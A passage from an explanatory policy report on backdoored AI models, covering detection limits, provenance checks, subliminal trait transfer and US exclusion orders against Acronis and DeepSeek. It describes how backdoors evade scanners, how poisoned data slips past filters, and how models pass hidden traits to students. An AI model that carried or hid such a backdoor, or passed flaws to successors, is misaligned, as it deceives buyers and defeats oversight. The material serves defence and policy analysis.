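A buyer who only suspects a backdoor can't use this defence, because it requires examples of prompts that activate the backdoor. Kaneko expects these examples to come from adversarial testing or incident investigations. The proof also concerns reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

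The proof also does not apply to an attacker who tailors the training text to a secret key, tampers with the random numbers used in training, or writes the backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko's example of the last method is a 2024 design by Draguns and colleagues that is intended to stop testers from eliciting the backdoor. A developer can use any of these methods, whereas an outsider who plants documents on the web has fewer options. The theory is therefore least reassuring about the supplier, which is the subject of most accusations.

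### When a defence can work

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, investigated whether one detector could work against every possible attacker. They assumed that the detector has the full training data and knows the exact distribution of clean data. Even so, if there is no limit to the number of different items the data could contain, some attack always reduces the detector to guessing. If the number is finite, the amount of training data needed for reliable detection grows with it. For the datasets they examined, universal detection was feasible only for the smallest tables.

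Detectors can still work well against particular attacks, as the TrojAI results showed, but their success always depends on some assumption about what the attacker did, even if their makers never state it. A buyer who reads that a scanner catches 88% of backdoors should ask which kinds of backdoors that figure covers.

A defender can also check each input as the model receives it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analysed this easier problem as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a clean model and then receives a random trigger. The attacker builds a backdoored model that answers differently on the trigger but agrees with the clean model on almost all inputs. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and must decide which pair it has received.

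One defence is to train new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then have them vote on the input being checked. Random inputs rarely include ones the attacker has altered, so the new models mostly learn the normal behaviour. If their vote differs from the suspect model's answer, the input is probably a trigger.

With unlimited computing power, this defence works when the share of altered inputs is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of a given type can label in every possible combination. A more flexible type of model has a higher d, so the attacker can alter a smaller share of inputs before the defence fails. An efficient version exists for any type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn.

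Some defences need much less computation. In small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, a trigger tends to need an unusually long series, so a defence can detect it by counting the questions. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for general logic circuits of moderate size, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but find it more plausible that a trained model could be hard to understand in a looser sense.

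All these defences rely on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the defender could not tell which of the two models was the original. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the positive results apply to a case that favours the defender. The researchers add that access to the training process might reveal a trigger that is hidden in the finished model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

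*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors. It compares the defence to washing one's hands, which removes germs without any need to see them and does no harm if there were none. The defence builds on an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around at 1,000, as clock hours do at 12, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find 17 + 25, which may be one of the bad inputs, a user picks a random number, say 640, and asks for 17 + 640, which is 657, and 25 − 640, which wraps around to 385. Adding those two answers gives 1,042, which wraps around to 42. Each of the three steps has a 15% chance of error, so at most 45% of attempts fail. If the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common answer will almost certainly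 be right.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same principle to models. When an attacker may have prepared for a question, they replace it with random questions that the attacker could not predict and combine the answers. The user needs no access to the weights and does not have to assume that the model is clean. The model must, however, be accurate on average, which the user can check with a random sample. The combined answer is then essentially what a clean model would have given, whatever the attacker did.

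The method's main restriction is that the task's correct answers must follow a pattern simple enough for answers to random questions to determine the answer to the original one. The proofs cover tasks in which the right answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function. Fourier-heavy functions include rules that depend on only a few yes-or-no inputs. The proofs also require a known distribution of inputs, such as values spread evenly over a range.

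The basic method for weighted sums can also lose precision, because errors grow in proportion to the number of input variables. With 100 variables, the suspect model's answers must usually be about 2,000 times as precise as the final answer the user wants. An improved version reduces this loss if the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

A credit score might come close to a weighted sum, but no simple formula describes good code or a fair summary of a report. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems, but the buyer of a coding assistant can't rely on the techniques yet.

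Other ways of cleaning a model have weaker guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that averaging a classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of an input can neutralise a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input. But an attacker who knows how much the copies differ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. They also proved that a developer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the standard method of further training, leaves it unchanged. A buyer would probably notice that the training had no effect, but could not rely on training to remove a backdoor.

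For language models, the evidence that backdoors can be removed comes from experiments rather than proofs. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a method that uses known backdoors to help eliminate unknown ones. The researchers tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on triggers ranging from one word to a paragraph. After treatment, the triggers still worked 2.9% to 5.9% of the time on average, depending on the model, and the models' ordinary performance barely changed.

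That may be good enough for a buyer who holds the weights and wants to reduce the risk without first settling the allegation. It might not stop an attacker who can try repeatedly. With an independent 5% chance of success per attempt, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. The experiment does not show how well the treatment would work against an attacker who had prepared for it.

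### What a scan does to a probability

A buyer who can't prove that a model is clean can still revise their estimate of the risk. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a backdoor, and uses a scanner that detects 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 such models, 200 would have a backdoor and 9,800 would be clean. The scanner would flag 160 of the backdoored models and miss 40. It would also flag 490 of the clean models and pass the other 9,310.

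Of the 9,350 models that passed the scan, 40 have a backdoor, so a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 2% to about 0.4%. Of the 650 flagged models, 160 have a backdoor, so an alarm raises the probability only to about 25%. This is because clean models are so much more common that even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

If a skilled attacker designs the backdoor to evade the scanner and the detection rate falls to 5%, the scanner flags backdoored and clean models equally often. The probability that the model has a backdoor then stays at 2% whatever the result. An undetectable backdoor, in the sense of the 2022 theorems, has this effect on every efficient test.

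The buyer usually won't know how skilled the attacker is. The table shows how the answer changes with this and other assumptions.

| Probability before the scan | Detection rate | False alarm rate | After a clean scan | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 2% | 5% (skilled attacker) | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 2% | 42.5% (half of attackers skilled) | 5% | 1.2% | 15% |
| 2% | 80% | 20% | 0.5% | 8% |
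| 30% | 80% | 5% | 8% | 87% |

If half of the attackers are skilled, they account for 95 of every 115 backdoored models that pass the scan. Running the same scanner again would help very little, because a backdoor designed to evade it would probably do so again. A scanner that works on a different principle would be more useful.

The detection rate is hard to know even when nobody is trying to evade the scanner. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that audit success varied greatly with how they had trained the models. The false alarm rate is often missing because, as Pichler and colleagues observed, almost all published defences had been tried only on backdoored models. Without that rate, nobody can work out how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor. If the true rate for Microsoft's scanner were 20%, which its small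 test on clean models can't rule out, an alarm would raise a suspected 2% chance of a backdoor to only about 8%.

The estimate after a clean scan depends as much on the starting probability as on the scanner, and the 2% here is only an illustration. Someone who starts at 2% would put the chance of a backdoor at 0.4% after a clean scan, while someone who starts at 30%, perhaps because of the supplier's ties to a government, would put it at about 8%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, so a scan can leave an accuser and a supplier about as far apart, in relative terms, as they were before.

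### Claims that testing can and cannot support

Testing can support a claim that specifies the kind of backdoor and the test conditions. For example, a tester can show that none of 10,000 listed phrases made a particular version of a model write insecure code at a given temperature. If the test prompts are a random sample of ordinary use, a tester can also put an upper limit on how often the model fails in that use.

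For some image classifiers, testers can do more than try examples. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) combines random sampling with mathematical verification to check that a network has no backdoor whose trigger is within a stated limit, such as a maximum size. The guarantee would not cover a larger trigger.

No existing test can show that a large language model has no backdoor of any kind. A supplier that advertises a model as "backdoor-free" because it passed a scan is claiming more than the scan can support. A more useful statement would specify which triggers and behaviours the scan covered, its detection and false alarm rates, and whether anyone had tried to evade it.

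The undetectability theorems prove that a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor in certain kinds of model, but not that any supplier has done so. An accuser therefore can't cite them in place of a working trigger. If the accuser insists that the backdoor is undetectable, neither a clean scan nor an alarm can count as evidence about the claim, and both sides have to rely on evidence from outside the finished model.

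## Evidence from how a model was made

When tests of a finished model can't settle an allegation, investigators can examine how the developer made the model. A model's provenance is the record of the data, code, people and machines that produced it. A complete and true record would resolve many allegations, because it would list any poisoned examples the developer secretly used in training. But a developer could falsify the record, and it is hard to produce one that outsiders can check.

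### Signed files and bills of materials

The easiest record to produce is a digital signature on the model's files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains the procedure. Software computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and writes all the hashes into a list. The publisher signs the list, and anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed list. Even a leading model takes little time to hash. A trillion parameters at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes, which a computer hashing a gigabyte a second would finish in about half an hour.

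Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its online catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Nvidia follows a specification described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) at Google, HiddenLayer and Nvidia.

A valid signature shows who published a model file and that nobody has changed it since. This protects buyers against a model swap, in which an attacker replaces the genuine weights with a poisoned copy. But the signature doesn't show that the file was clean when signed, since a developer who plants a backdoor can sign the result like any other model. If a signed model turns out to have a backdoor, the signature at least rules out tampering by anyone who handled the file after it was signed.

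A bill of materials lists a product's components, which for a model would include the datasets, the software and any earlier model the developer started from. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats that software companies already use for such lists, have added fields for models and datasets. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the web address and date of each document they collect, and to note which model wrote each piece of synthetic text. This takes little computing power but a lot of record-keeping when the training text runs to trillions of words. The EU's AI Act requires much less detail, asking only for a public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model.

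On its own, a bill of materials shows only what the supplier has declared. It is most useful after someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned, because buyers can then see which of their models used it. It doesn't reveal datasets the supplier left out or undetected poisoning in the listed ones.

Filters are unlikely to remove all such poison. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. For 250 poisoned documents to get through, an attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model of that size, which has not been tested.

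### Tamper-evident training logs

A training log records what the developer did with the data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a version in which the developer first fixes a hash of the list of training documents and another of the starting weights. A hash links each later entry to the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. An auditor can recompute the chain and check that it ends at the released model. This prevents the developer from rewriting the log afterwards, but not from making false entries.

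To catch false entries, someone has to repeat part of the training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that logs fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after every update, then repeats a random sample of updates to check that the results match. When it repeated 1% of updates, it caught nearly every attack that used enough undeclared data to poison a model. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer with the system than without it.

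The attacks in this test were spread evenly over the run, which makes random checks more likely to catch them. If an attack affects k updates and the system checks a random 1% of all updates, the chance of missing every affected one is about 0.99^k, which is 5% for 300 updates but 99% for a single update. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that 250 poisoned documents contain about 287,000 tokens, and one update of a large model can use several million. An attacker could therefore fit all the poisoned documents into one update, although a backdoor learned in a single update might not last.

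A log detailed enough to repeat any update needs a lot of storage. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang calculate that one copy of the weights of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is 810 gigabytes. Keeping a copy for each of a million updates would require 810,000 terabytes. Liu and Sharma keep fingerprints instead, and have opened a public leaderboard for researchers who want to certify their training runs. Regulators of leading models had nothing comparable in June 2026. Enforcement still relied on developers' own reports about themselves, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang.

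### Hardware attestation

Attestation is a chip's signed record of what software it loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on Nvidia's recent AI chips. The software runs in encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware measures the software at launch and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, so others can check remotely what is running.

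A statement about software doesn't cover training data unless the software also hashes the data. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a system that does this. The system's total overhead was 0.014% in one configuration and 5.61% in another when training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a single Nvidia chip. Leading models train on many thousands of chips, so these figures are a weak guide to the overhead at that scale. Many older data centres offer this protection only on their main processors, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training on those processors as often impractical.

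Attestation has a more immediate use in online services. Banerjee and Aarne propose that providers use it to prove to customers which model and system prompt they are getting.

The hardware identifies a program but does not evaluate it. If an approved training program reads a poisoned dataset, the chip will still sign an accurate statement about the run.

### Repeating the training from published data

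If a developer publishes its data and code, outsiders could in principle repeat the training and compare the weights. Rounding makes this difficult. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. AI chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so even a faithful repeat ends with slightly different weights, and an auditor can't be sure that a small difference came only from rounding. Projects such as OLMo and Pythia publish their data and recipes, but nobody can confirm through an exact match that those recipes produced the models.

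In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made the training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model exactly repeatable by fixing the order of every operation. Their company, Gensyn, published the full training data, regular copies of the weights and a hash for each training step. An auditor can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and must get exactly the same bits. Repeating all of the roughly 85,000 steps isn't feasible on a single machine, so the team wants many auditors to share the work.

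If auditors check every step of pre-training, they establish that the published data and code produced the released weights. That rules out a backdoor from undisclosed data, which many accusers suspect. The published data could still contain poisoned examples, but anyone can search for them. Any later fine-tuning would need its own audit.

Training OPEN-1B took about five times as much computing time as ordinary training. At that rate, a run that normally costs $100 million would cost $500 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a method with an overhead of only 1.6% to 8.2%, but it makes training repeatable only on the same type of machine, so an auditor would need access to matching hardware. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't repeat the training at any price.

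### Statistical and cryptographic proof

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's account of training without repeating the whole run. The developer gives the auditor its data, its code and copies of the weights saved during training. A model predicts text it was just trained on unusually well. For each saved copy, the auditor therefore compares the prediction error on the data supposedly used just before that save with the error on data held out of training. If the developer invented that copy or skipped much of the data, the expected difference is missing.

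The developer must also compute the order of the training data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one bit of the dataset produces a completely different order, so the developer can't swap in a cleaner dataset afterwards and claim that it led to the same weights.

These tests added 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any segments of training that the auditor repeats. In experiments on GPT-2, they detected invented checkpoints and missing data. An auditor can't test a model's memory of documents that the developer never disclosed, but could expose those documents by repeating the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss small additions to the training data, and so can't yet detect an inserted backdoor.

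Researchers have since tried to choose those segments better. *ReplayAudit* (2026) considers a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company seals a record of how the error and the weights changed during training, and the auditor uses rankings from that record to decide which segments to repeat.

A cryptographic proof offers more certainty. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can convince others that a calculation was correct without revealing its private numbers. As *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains, such a proof can certify that each update used the data and weights the developer had committed to in advance. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start because it can leave most of the model unchanged.

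Proving how a leading model was trained still takes too much computation to be practical. VeriLoRA, one of the more advanced systems, takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters, so a thousand steps would take almost three days. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of roughly 500,000-fold overhead. Their own design would check randomly chosen parts of the run against hashes and recorded network traffic. Nobody has built it yet, but they estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, though both are increasingly important in leading models.

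A proof of this kind would show that certain data produced certain weights, and it would still hold if the data were poisoned. Keeping the data secret makes this problem worse, because outsiders can't search it for poison.

### Thompson's compiler and trust in the tools

All these checks depend on tools that somebody else made. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine instructions. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program.

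Anyone who read the altered compiler's source code would notice this, so Thompson added a second trick. Whenever the altered compiler translated clean source code for the compiler, it inserted both tricks into the result. He could then delete them from the source code. The source code of the login program and the compiler would look clean, but every new compiler built with the old one would still contain both tricks.

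OPEN-1B has a similar weak point. Auditors rerun its training steps with Gensyn's proprietary software library. If the library secretly altered the calculation, the rerun would contain the same alteration and the hashes would match. Using a different brand of chip wouldn't help, because the same library runs on all of them. There is no evidence that Gensyn did this, but its published data can't rule it out. Liu and Sharma likewise assume that a dishonest developer can't forge or modify the small program that signs their log. With attestation, the buyer must trust the chip's manufacturer.

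Moving trust to a toolmaker can still be an improvement, since the toolmaker may have no stake in the allegation. An auditor can reduce the remaining risk by repeating the steps with independently written software. ReplayAudit mentions one building block for this, Hawkeye, which exactly reproduces an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor.

### Models derived from a suspect model

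Suspicion of one model extends to the models and products built on it. A fine-tuned version starts with the suspect weights, and fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Even a perfect record of the fine-tuning wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't cover the original training.

Products vary more in how they use a suspect model. One may run the model's weights, while another contains only code written with its help, which engineers can inspect like any other code. The American ban on DeepSeek also covers products developed using its models, so suppliers may need to know exactly how they used them. A bill of materials that names the base model would help.

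The hardest case is a model trained on another model's outputs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes one example, in which the researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

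Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. This would limit the risk considerably, since a company could train its own model on a suspect model's outputs without picking up hidden traits in this way. Later experiments have found some transfer between different base models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training two students on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The other student, from Meta's Llama family, did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, though smaller repeats showed the same gap. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, which included models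 of different sizes and families that split text into tokens in compatible ways.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors and skills, like a harmless fondness for bears, can pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its answers. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to general instructions. The copy's letter-counting accuracy reached 59.8% in the best set-up. A similar copy reached 26.6% when trained on answers from a teacher that had not been taught to count letters. A student built on a different base model did not improve.

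It's uncertain how much this matters for commercial models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. If that is right, the risk is lower for developers who train all the weights. But Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, and a language model failed to filter out its poisoned examples even when it was told exactly how the attack worked. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, that attack uses ordinary language and does pass between model families.

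For now, a model trained on a suspect model's outputs deserves more suspicion if the two share a base model. Finding nothing wrong in those outputs is weak reassurance, whether or not the models share a base. Developers use their own models to write training data for the next generation, so a compromised model could pass a flaw to its successors.

### The *AI Integrity* programme

Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* report, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, combines records of this kind with other defences. Its programme has four parts:

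1. **Infrastructure security** protects the weights, the training data and the data filters from tampering. For example, more than one person would have to approve any change to a dataset.
2. **Data auditing** searches the training data for poison and records where the data came from.
3. **Model auditing** tests the model and examines its weights throughout development.
4. **AI control** assumes that a flaw may remain, and limits and monitors what the model can do in use.

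The report asks the US government for four measures to support this. Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. NIST would write voluntary security standards with three levels, the highest designed to withstand a leading state's operation with 1,000 people and a budget of about $1 billion. A new centre would let developers and security agencies share information about attacks, with legal protection. Government research agencies would fund work on detection, infrastructure security and control.

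This programme would be most useful to an honest developer that wants to keep attackers out. It would do less to settle an allegation against the developer itself, because the developer would run many of the safeguards and keep the records. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge part of this problem when they note that executives can often override security controls. Their information-sharing centre would include five American developers and no foreign ones, so a company like DeepSeek could not use it to answer its accusers. AI control is the exception, because a buyer can use it to monitor and restrict a model without the supplier's help.

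### Trade secrets and copyright

Developers have a strong objection to full disclosure because training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues' method requires giving an auditor the data, the code and the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the data and the weights but usually reveal the training procedure, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would keep the procedure private too.

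Copyright gives developers another reason to keep their data private. If a company published its full training data, authors and publishers could search it for their work and sue. Even a private log could expose the company to lawsuits. Liu and Sharma's system lets outsiders check whether a particular text was in the training data. This would help an investigator look for a known poisoned document, but it could also help a publisher look for its books.

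These objections are much weaker against confidential inspection than against publishing everything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that developers send the full record to a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors would repeat parts of the training. Britain had a comparable arrangement for Huawei's equipment, and inspectors found poor engineering but did not settle the original suspicion. An American agency and a Chinese developer would first have to agree on who runs the data centre and whose chips and software it uses.

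## How governments buy or ban AI without proof of a flaw

Governments usually have to decide what to buy long before anyone could set up an inspection of that kind. The US government has a standing procedure for excluding technology suppliers, which requires officials to find that a product poses a risk but doesn't require them to find a flaw. This lets them act while an allegation is unresolved. They used the procedure against DeepSeek in 2026.

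### The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act

Congress passed the Act in December 2018, a year after it had barred Kaspersky by name. Under the Act, officials no longer need a new law for each supplier. They can issue an exclusion order, which bars agencies or their contractors from buying or using a named supplier's products, or a removal order, which requires agencies to remove products from their systems. The Act, in govinfo's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, sets out the procedure, and eCFR's *General Regulations* (2021) contains more detailed rules.

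The Federal Acquisition Security Council assesses the supplier. A senior official from the White House budget office chairs it, and its members include Homeland Security, the Pentagon, the FBI, the NSA and NIST. The council can open a case on its own initiative, at the written request of an agency head, or on information from anyone it finds credible, which could include a competitor of the supplier.

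The rules suggest factors for the council to consider, such as the product's access to data, whether it sends data abroad, the supplier's ties to a foreign government and the laws of the countries where it operates. They do not require anyone to test the product. The council must carry out "appropriate due diligence", but it may do this by reviewing information and judging its reliability. NIST advises on its own security standards and has no duty to examine the product.

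Foreign ownership alone cannot justify an order. But much of the case against a supplier can rest on its home country, because the council may consider that country's laws and the supplier's personal and professional ties to its government.

The standard of evidence is low. The rules define supply chain risk as the risk that someone "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functionality, extract data" or otherwise manipulate a product to spy or disrupt. The council does not have to find that anyone has done so, and the rules set no minimum probability. In Matsuoka's scheme for grading evidence, a supplier's capability and motive amount only to a hypothesis, but a well-documented hypothesis may meet the Act's standard.

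If the council recommends an order, it must summarise its risk assessment, including any significant contrary information. It must also discuss the less intrusive measures it considered and explain why they were not reasonably available.

The council then notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to reply with information and arguments. The notice gives the council's criteria and the information behind the recommendation, but only as far as national security and law enforcement allow. Where feasible, it also describes steps that might lead the council to withdraw the recommendation. A supplier suspected of a hidden flaw could send test results or training records, but it might not know what evidence it had to answer.

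Officials must keep the notice confidential unless an order follows. If a supplier persuades the council to drop the case, this protects it from the kind of publicity that lowered Supermicro's share price. The public may therefore hear about excluded suppliers but not cleared ones, so outsiders can't work out how often the council drops a case.

Three officials review the recommendation and the supplier's reply, and each can issue orders for a different part of the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security covers civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense covers the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence covers the intelligence agencies and the systems that hold their most restricted information. They must review every order at least once a year, and they can narrow or cancel an order but not widen it.

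A supplier has 60 days to challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the Kaspersky ban. No other court can hear the case first. The review provisions, also in govinfo's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, let the judges strike down an order that is arbitrary, violates the Constitution or breaks the required procedure. The judges can also strike down an order that lacks "substantial support" in the government's record or in classified evidence, which they may read but the supplier may not. The government therefore has to defend its reasons for fearing sabotage or spying, which is much easier than proving that either took place.

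Orders bind private companies through their government contracts. A standard clause, FAR's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), forbids contractors to supply a banned product or to use one in performing the contract. Contractors must check a government website for new orders at least every three months. If a new order could affect their supply chain, they must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means reviewing information they already have and does not require an audit.

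A contractor that finds a banned product must report it within three business days. Within another ten business days, it must explain what it did to keep such products out and what more it will do. It must pass most of these duties on to its subcontractors, including those that sell ordinary commercial products. If an order is issued after a contract has begun, the ban applies only once the agency amends the contract, but the contractor must look for the product and report it even without an amendment.

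### The first order, against Acronis

The government published its first order under the Act in September 2025, almost seven years after Congress passed the law. The order excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity and data protection company, from work for the intelligence agencies, and was issued by the Director of National Intelligence's office. Roberts, Alvarado and Damalouji (2025) point out in *Order Up* that the published order gave no reason and had no end date. It also appeared to have been in force since 11 July, more than two months before contractors could read it.

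The Act requires officials to give their reasons to the supplier, within the limits of national security, but not to the public, so Acronis may know more than its customers. Those customers can't tell whether the government found a flaw, distrusted someone connected with the company, or had some other concern, so they can't judge whether the same problem affects them.

The order covered only intelligence work, but it also affected purchasing elsewhere in the government. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for the whole government, removed Acronis products from its online store. It also announced that it would remove them from its main contracts with commercial suppliers. An agency with no connection to intelligence would then find the software harder to buy, although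 no order barred it from buying it.

### The DeepSeek order

Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, issued the order against DeepSeek, dated 24 July 2026, after reviewing the council's recommendation. The public learned of it only on 19 October, when the department released a notice that appeared in the Federal Register the next day. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the order at length.

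An order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems or those that hold the most restricted intelligence.

An agency that wants to keep a product has 60 days to ask for an exception. It must give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a critical part of its work, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decides. Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the notice became public. The agencies may have had the order since July, but a software company that sold them a product built on DeepSeek might have learned of it too late to help them ask for an exception.

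Many of the department's stated concerns would disappear if an agency downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers with no outside connection.

| Stated ground | Type of concern | If an agency runs the weights itself |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China, and prompts may carry sensitive data there | Data access | No longer applies |
| Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal information, and DeepSeek may track users | Data access | No longer applies |
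| Researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app | Data access, through ordinary security flaws | No longer applies |
| Chinese law gives the authorities broad access to private companies' infrastructure | State influence | The state can't get the prompts from DeepSeek, but could still put pressure on the company over future models |
| The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" | Hidden behaviour | Still applies |

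These grounds do not include an allegation that DeepSeek's models contain a backdoor. The sentence about malware comes closest, but it describes only a possibility, and the department's summary of risks includes no trigger, harmful behaviour or test of the weights to support it. Malware usually means a harmful program, which someone could hide in the files that come with a model, where an ordinary security scan might find it. "Other security vulnerabilities" could include a backdoor, but it could also include the weakness to hijacking that NIST measured in DeepSeek's models in 2025, which any attacker could exploit.

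The data-access grounds are much stronger. The department's sources include DeepSeek's privacy policy and a security firm's analysis of the iPhone app, which outsiders can check. These grounds justify keeping DeepSeek's app and online service off government computers whatever the weights contain, but they don't apply to a copy of the weights on an isolated government server. The department's only remaining grounds against such a copy are a general distrust of the developer and a possibility that it could have raised about any model.

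Some members of Congress have made stronger claims. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China blamed DeepSeek's open-weight models for "serious cyber security risks" and cited CrowdStrike's tests, though CrowdStrike had thought it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. The committee also pointed to reports that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models. Such use is weak evidence of a flaw in the weights, since anyone can download them.

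China's government objected to the ban. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' rights (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). Her reported remarks did not address where DeepSeek keeps its data or what Chinese law allows. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

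The ban followed several narrower ones. States including New York, Texas and Virginia began barring DeepSeek from government systems in January 2025, according to Leodex's *US declines to blacklist DeepSeek despite security reviews*. South Korea restricted it on government computers the next month because of concerns about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). A US law from December 2025 prohibited DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists exceptions for national security and research.

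OODA Loop's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* summarises a Reuters report that a US interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to a trade blacklist. According to Reuters' sources, the administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Because diplomacy can affect such decisions, an outsider can't infer from the government's measures how dangerous it considers a supplier.

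### Tracing products built on DeepSeek

The ban on products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is the hardest part of the order to carry out. It clearly covers an online assistant that sends its prompts to DeepSeek's servers, and a product that runs DeepSeek's weights. Read literally, "developed using" could also cover a program whose author used DeepSeek to write some of the code, or a model that another company trained partly on DeepSeek's answers, though these cases are less clear.

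The department's concerns about data all apply to a product that sends prompts to China, but none apply to one that runs the weights on an American server. The order requires agencies to remove either kind of covered product unless they obtain an exception.

Products that use DeepSeek's models are difficult to find because DeepSeek gives its weights away. A company can download them without a contract or an invoice and rename the model before building it into a product. The next company in the supply chain may know only the new name. DeepSeek also made some of its released models by further training other developers' models on R1's responses, so a product's records might list the original developer and leave out DeepSeek.

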